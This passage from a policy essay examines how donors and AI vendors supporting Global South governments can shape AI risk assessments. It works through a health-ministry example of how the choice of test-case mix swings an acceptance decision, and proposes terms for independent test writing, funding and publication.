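The Gulf states have money and computing power. The United Arab Emirates runs an AI for Development initiative for Africa. An Emirati foundation helped write a September 2026 paper that asks philanthropists to pay for independent evaluation, local-language data and the technicians who keep systems running after a pilot ends. It notes that institutions can take a decade to build, while most grants last one to three years. The paper is unusually clear about what donors neglect, but the meeting that launched it included two companies that sell AI, Microsoft and the Emirati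 firm G42, according to Gulf News' *AI investment boom leaves social impact behind*.

Companies themselves offer courses, credits and sometimes early access. At Bridgetown, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said that AI was in some ways moving faster than safety but also needed to spread faster, especially in the Global South. Both statements may be right, but Microsoft earns money from the spread of AI.

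| Source of help | What it gives | Who controls it | Best use for assessing risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two scientific reviews | Summaries of published evidence | Expert writers and panel members | Finding out what others know and have not tested |
| Network of institutes | Joint tests and shared methods | Member governments | Training evaluators and graders |
| UN capacity network | Courses and services from member centres | Each centre, with UN support | Asking for one specific skill |
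| India | Funded places on short courses | Indian government | Training officials, if it adds a course on testing |
| China | Training and open-weight models | Government, universities and companies | Testing models on local machines |
| United States | Export packages and leading closed models | Government and companies | Testing before purchase, while access lasts |
| Gulf states | Online courses, grants and computing | Governments and foundations | Paying for computing and evaluation |
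| AI companies | Courses, credits and model access | The company | Learning how its own product works |

### Can a helper shape the findings?

A company that supplies a health ministry with a model, a course and a ready-made test can get a good result without falsifying anything. Suppose the ministry rejects any model that fails on 5 percent or more of a 500-case test, and the company's model fails on 2 percent of the company's tidy exam questions but 9 percent of the cases that local nurses wrote. The model would probably pass if the test used only the company's questions.

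| Company's questions | Nurses' cases | Total failures | Failure rate | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 100 | 8 + 9 = 17 | 3.4% | Accept |
| 200 | 300 | 4 + 27 = 31 | 6.2% | Reject |

The answers and grades are of the same quality in both rows. Only the mixture of the two sets differs, so whoever chooses the mixture determines the decision. The ministry can avoid this particular problem by reporting results for the two sets separately and basing its decision on the nurses' cases.

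Helpers can also influence how officials think about testing, even when acting in good faith. Officials trained on one company's tools may find that company's models easier to test and may not notice what the tools leave out. A foreign institute focused mainly on bioweapons will teach methods of testing for bioweapons risks.

McNeil (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN's Vision Entrenches It*, makes a similar argument about the UN. He writes that the UN panel warns about the power of a few companies, while UN plans to spread AI rely on those same companies for computing, expertise and investment. He also thinks that deciding what counts as a risk or an opportunity is partly political, however careful the science. That is hard to dispute, since the panel's 40 experts can't study everything.

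His first point is strong for data centres but weaker for assessment. The panel's November brief, published after his article, says countries can adapt open-weight models with rented computing power and local data. A large American or Chinese company may still own the rented machines, but it has little control over which questions a ministry asks the model or how nurses grade the answers.

There are reasons to worry that a helper could change a result, but evidence that one has done so is harder to find. The institutions that commissioned the child-welfare audit in Latin America, not the foreign auditor, kept it private, so a rule requiring publication has to bind the government as well as the donor.

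### Terms to ask for

The most useful safeguard is to have someone other than the supplier write the test cases and grade the answers. The supplier can still provide the model and explain how it runs. If the ministry has enough independent staff for only one of these jobs, they should write the cases, because a later reviewer can regrade saved answers but can't grade answers that were never collected.

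Several funders are better than one, provided their interests differ. Suppose a $300,000 unit gets $100,000 each from its own government, a development bank and a foundation. If one funder leaves, the unit loses the equivalent of two of its five analysts, but a $100,000 reserve would cover the loss for a year. If the bank is financing a chatbot that the unit is assessing, and the foundation belongs to the chatbot's vendor, both have an interest in a successful launch. The government may have one too if the minister has already announced the product.

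The agreement can say when and how the results will come out. A workable version might be:

1. The testers publish the method, the failure limit and the funders' names before they see any results. They keep the questions private.
2. The supplier and the ministry get the draft at the same time and have 30 days to correct factual errors or ask for the removal of personal data and security details.
3. The testers publish on day 31, whether the result is good or bad.
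4. If anyone ends the funding early, the testers may still publish what they have found.

Serious security flaws need an exception, because publishing one before a fix exists could help attackers. The exception should have its own deadline, such as 90 days, and an independent person should decide whether to extend it. Otherwise a supplier could delay publication of any embarrassing result by calling it a security problem.

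Running the same cases on a competing model from another country also helps. If both models fail in the same places, that suggests a problem with the language rather than the supplier. The comparison is cheap and gives the ministry an alternative if negotiations go badly.

Some helpers will refuse these terms, and a poor government may not be able to insist on them. It can still accept the low-risk parts of the offer. A course on how a product works is useful even if the company won't allow an unfavourable report, and computing credits are useful if the ministry can run any model with them. But if a supplier wants to choose the questions, grade the answers and approve the report, the ministry would do better to decline the test and pay two nurses to spend a week trying the chatbot.
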